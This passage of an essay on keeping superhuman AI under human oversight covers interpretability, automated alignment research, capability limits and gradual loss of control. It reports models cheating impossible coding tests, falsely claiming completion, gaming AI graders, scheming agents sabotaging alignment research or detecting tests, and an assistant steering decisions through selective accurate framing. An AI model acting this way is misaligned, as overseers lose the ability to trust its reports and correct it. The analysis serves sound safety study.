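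If this is right, the first systems to transform research will be near the peak of the curve, where models are easiest to read. This is the same ordering as Christiano's, applied to a model's internals instead of its work. These systems would also be good candidates for what Olah calls microscope AI, in which people train a powerful model and study its internals to learn what it has discovered about the world, but never let it act. This gets harder past the peak, where the most valuable discoveries would be ones people have no names for.

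An overseer would need to know how far past human ability the peak lies and how steeply readability falls afterwards, but the curve is a conjecture and doesn't specify either.

### Evidence for and against it

Some evidence from language models fits the rising part. Lindsey and colleagues found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A single feature for smallness that works in English, French and Chinese is closer to what a person means by "small" than a separate feature for the word in each language.

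Evidence from image recognition is mixed. In 2022 Manoj Kumar and colleagues compared how image classifiers and people judge whether two pictures look alike. Making a classifier more accurate brought its judgements closer to people's up to a point, but the most accurate modern classifiers matched people less well. This is roughly the pattern Hubinger described. But it isn't clear that the most accurate classifiers had found better concepts than people's. They may have scored well on one test by relying on details of its pictures that people rightly ignore.

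In another study, from 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to work out what individual units in nine vision models responded to. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than one from 2014. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are easier to interpret, at least for single units. But if networks spread their concepts across many units, people may find the units confusing even when the concepts are clear.

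Chess should be the best place to look for the conjectured decline in interpretability past human ability, since chess programs surpassed people long ago. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of the network they studied, as the conjecture would predict. But McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero, and grandmasters have learned a few of its newer ideas. This evidence suggests that the decline is gentle, or at least uneven, but chess has a small board and fixed rules, so it may have less room for alien concepts than biology or economics.

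With all such evidence, it is hard to tell whether a system's concepts are alien to people or researchers' tools are separating them badly. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted when the neuron would be active. Only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Nobody took this as a sign of superhuman concepts, because GPT-2 is a weak model. Its neurons probably each mixed several concepts together. If a later system produced the same scores, researchers could be less sure of that explanation, because its concepts might really be alien.

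Better tools would solve the problem if the second explanation is right. If the first is right, people would have to learn the concept, as they did with some of AlphaZero's, or work without a name for it. Pierucci and colleagues' point about nameless patterns is partly reassuring, because researchers can measure and alter a feature they can't describe. If a feature became active before nearly all of a system's bad decisions, overseers could use it as an alarm. But without knowing what the feature stood for, they would have no good way to predict which bad decisions it would miss.

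## Accepting, refusing or delegating decisions that people cannot check

Overseers will sometimes have to decide on a proposal when no test, debate or alarm has settled whether it is sound. In a 2018 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people cannot understand. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. Christiano said that refusing for this reason would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

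When people cannot check the argument for a decision, they can also put off the decision until somebody understands the argument, or ask an AI system that they have more reason to trust.

| Choice | What people give up | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The chance to stop a bad proposal | Failure would be cheap or easy to reverse |
| Refuse | Whatever the proposal would have achieved | Failure would be a disaster, and a familiar alternative exists |
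| Delay | The benefit while they wait | They can probably learn enough in time |
| Delegate | Their own judgement | They have good evidence that the judge is honest and competent |

People who accept a proposal they don't understand are usually relying on the system's record. Suppose a good proposal would gain *B*, a bad one would lose *L*, and this one has a probability *p* of being good. Accepting it produces a net gain on average only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If a bad accelerator would waste four times as much money as a good one would save, *p* has to be above 80 per cent. A system that was right only 80 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 14 proposals in a row right, so 14 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that the system is right more often than that.

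If a bad decision would do 999 times as much harm as a good one would do good, *p* has to be above 99.9 per cent, and the same standard of evidence requires about 3,000 successes in a row. Few systems will have made 3,000 comparable proposals before people ask them for one with such high stakes. Even a record that long would be poor evidence if the system behaved well only while the stakes were low.

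Refusing avoids this problem but may not prevent the harm. Christiano said in the interview that competition is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because developers can't go slowly when others aren't. He then qualified this, saying that most people would want nicer things next year even without competition, and guessed that the problem might then be a third as large. If one laboratory refused every design it couldn't follow, a less careful competitor could build those designs and take its customers. Refusing is sometimes risky in itself, too. If the engineers keep the dam's gates shut because they don't understand the warning, they are relying on the wall to hold.

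### Having AI systems align their successors

The most ambitious delegation would hand over alignment research itself. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Developers start with a system, Agent 0, that they are confident is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align a slightly stronger system, Agent 1, and to estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the probability is low enough, Agent 1 joins the work on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to do the research needed for the next.

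At first, the agents would write code and run experiments while people chose the research directions and interpreted the results. Later, the agents would propose new lines of research and write most of the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. The human researchers would then be much like a funding body that reads reports from the scientists it pays.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that this plan could lead honest agents and careful people to produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. The plan could also fail if Agent 0 was scheming after all and sabotaged the research. The researchers might also fail to find a way to align the next agent, but then they would know that they had failed.

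They think this could happen because much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on others. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics could recover because the mistake did no lasting harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the error.

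Deciding what an experiment shows is one of the hard tasks. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

An assessment that combines several tests can also be badly wrong even if the reported reliability of each test is accurate. Suppose a laboratory runs five tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 10 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if half of each test's failures have a common cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, all five will miss it about 5 per cent of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

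People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents will also make some errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Because copies of an agent share the same training, agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than one copy's answer.

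Many of today's errors are easy to catch. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports having finished 29 per cent of the time. Both rates come from the companies' own evaluations, where the researchers knew that the task was impossible, but they would not know whether an open question in alignment can be solved.

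In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that there are many ways to fail but thinks there is a real chance of success. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, such as experiments on models, from conceptual work, such as arguing about how a superintelligence would behave in conditions nobody can reproduce. People can check empirical work more easily, so Carlsmith would automate it first and use the results to make conceptual work safer to automate. For example, AI agents might develop better ways to detect deception, which researchers could then use on the agents that write conceptual arguments.

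Even if this works, AI may speed up other AI research more, because progress there is easier to measure. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that developers can try again after failing to make a model more capable, while one failure in alignment could be final. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

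### Judging research proposals

Agents that took over alignment research would have to choose which experiments to run, and a poor choice can waste a lot of time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can make this kind of judgement. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety experiments, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

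The researchers often disagreed, sometimes about whether a technique would work and sometimes because someone had misread a proposal. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers an estimated 53 per cent of the time. Among preferences they were strongly confident of after discussion, the estimate was 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77 per cent.

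The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, though they were among the best models at general agentic work. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes a similar gap between ability and judgement in a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. It adds that Astra seems very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly.

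The test may underestimate both the researchers and Fable. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable wrote very little before answering and apparently couldn't search the web. Fable also did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

A more basic limitation is that the test measures agreement with people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful research. If a future model scored 55 per cent, it might have poor judgement, or it might have noticed something that the researchers had missed in ten minutes. Poor judgement is by far the more likely explanation for the models of 2026. But the test would become less informative just as models became good enough to take over the research, and people would need another reason to trust them.

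### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is broader than the usual form of delay, which holds back one decision or one model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the statement's reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The statement applies this reasoning even to a perfectly aligned system. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

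Stephen Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if laboratories would stop until they met the conditions. But how well a movable limit works depends heavily on who decides when to move it, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI named no outside verifier.

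A limit also needs a measure, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, measured after a model's first stage of training. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI has measured this loss since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

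Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not become weaker each time developers found a way to train equally good models with less computing power. It would also directly address one of the causes of lost oversight described earlier, since OpenAI's study found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as their perplexity falls.

The proposed limits concern how AI compares with people, which perplexity doesn't measure. Even small language models predict text better than people do, so perplexity can't show when a system has surpassed people at physics or persuasion. OpenAI knows what a loss of 0.76 means because it has built models that reached it, but it would have to set the next limit without knowing what models past that limit could do.

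Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. He also listed drawbacks, including that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

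Kaplan expects that if laboratories agreed to limit only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's study gives this concern some support, because it found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow one threat to monitoring while making another worse. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and each laboratory calculates it on its own private code, so nobody can compare the figures directly. He suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

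Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much such a limit might slow progress. He measured how fast reasoning models with downloadable weights had improved when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same. On an index that combines many benchmarks, they improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this held for the leading laboratories, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34.

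Ivanov doubts that the estimate carries over, because laboratories under a limit would put far more effort into everything the limit didn't cover. He therefore treats halving the speed as the most a limit could achieve. Eleven extra months could still be valuable if people used them to learn to monitor the models they already had. A milestone for lifting the limit could include evidence that they had learned to do this, for instance from comprehension audits.

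### What ants could ask of people

A laboratory that has waited as long as it can may still have to accept work that nobody understands. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, asks whether accepting such work could go well even if the AI did exactly what people had asked. People can't give examples of options that no person could imagine, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

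| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks that ants recognise, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters near ant colonies | They farm anteaters so that they can release them beside colonies and spear them |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
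| Give the ants information, but never act | The ants learn where to find food, but can't grasp what an infection is |
| Act, but only in ways that ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Act freely, but never alter the ant hill | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about the ants' wishes and sends some of them travelling at nearly the speed of light |

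Several of these rules forbid anything the ants can't understand, and each time the fungus kills the ants. Under the looser rules, the humans can do much more, but the ants can't tell whether it is what they wanted. They could not understand an anteater farm even if someone explained it. In the last memoir, the humans try their best to work out what the ants want, but Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want from modern physics. He finds no completely satisfactory arrangement.

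He also suggests that many alignment researchers may have a less extreme kind of AI in mind. Much depends on whether people would be like the ants, which is again what Deutsch and McGinn disagree about. An ant can't learn that infections exist, but a medieval villager could learn, without knowing any more biology, that a living thing too small to see was causing a disease and that a certain powder would kill it. The villager could then ask what else the powder does and who has tried it. People may often be able to get this kind of partial explanation from an AI system, which would give them better grounds for a decision than the ants had.

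### Alice and her assistant

The essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes a world where people rely on partial explanations. Alice is the chief executive of a company that maintains an AI system called SuperMind, and she can't understand the details of its work. Overnight, her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, reviews the company's latest research and builds models and demonstrations to explain it. AI systems from another company check Bob's plans. In the morning, Alice questions Bob for several hours, and together they settle on a few important decisions, which she thinks over at lunch.

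Alice can do this because she asks how SuperMind's projects will affect the things she recognises and cares about, rather than how the projects work. For example, she knows that a vast underground building is a data centre, although its equipment is unlike anything in a 2025 data centre. People also keep the power to stop the AI systems and change their values, even when the systems are convinced that people want something else.

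This would be a good way to handle the particle accelerator. Alice could ask what the machine will cost, whether it could be dangerous, and what would happen if the argument about physics were wrong. Experts could check some of the answers, and she could demand a smaller trial before approving the rest.

But Alice sees only the effects that Bob includes. Suppose Bob can present a decision accurately in ten ways, and can predict that Alice would approve it after seeing any of three and refuse it after seeing any of the other seven. Bob can then get either answer without lying, so Alice is in charge of the decision only if Bob wants her to make it for herself. Holland and colleagues raised a similar problem with debaters who choose accurate evidence that also hints at something else.

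The essay largely accepts this. It assumes that people have already solved the main technical and political problems, and that a global institution led by people sets the rules for nearly all powerful AI systems. Another character, Charlie, interviews AI systems about their work and gives them feedback, but he couldn't catch one that meant to deceive him, so the essay relies on other AI systems to do that. It says that the arrangement would eventually fail if everyone in Alice's position stopped trying. Alice's example shows how people might remain in charge once they have trustworthy AI, but it doesn't explain how they could find out whether their AI is trustworthy.

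People may also lose some of their authority over the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents will be subject to law, use contracts and courts, and help to write, interpret and enforce the law. They can already draft legislation and write opinions like a judge's. In Alice's world, people might still vote on every rule for AI systems but rely on those systems to draft the rules and explain what they mean. Kolt hopes that people and AI agents can reshape the law together in a way that preserves human agency, but existing law was not written with such agents in mind.

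### What laboratory leaders have said

OpenAI's leaders argued in November 2026 for keeping people in charge. Early that month, Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reported that Altman had warned against handing over decisions to advanced AI. In an interview on 18 November, he said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differed about the risks and safeguards.

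Altman and Brockman wrote in their statement on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Four days later, Kaplan wrote on behalf of Anthropic that people must not let AI systems build better successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight.

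None of them argued for handing over control, but both companies sell systems that make decisions for people. Handing over a single task can still leave people in charge. A passenger who lets a car choose the route chooses the destination and can judge the result on arrival. The particle accelerator example also involves a single task, but people may be unable to judge the result for years.

Delegated tasks can also add up to a loss of control. Suppose a city lets an AI system adjust the valves in its water network, then schedule the repairs, and later draw up the budget for new pipes. People set the goal for each task. After 20 years, the engineers who knew how to run the network by hand have retired, and the council can't overrule the system without risking the water supply. The city has lost control by accident, as Altman warned could happen, although the council approved every step and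 could easily have refused any of the early ones.
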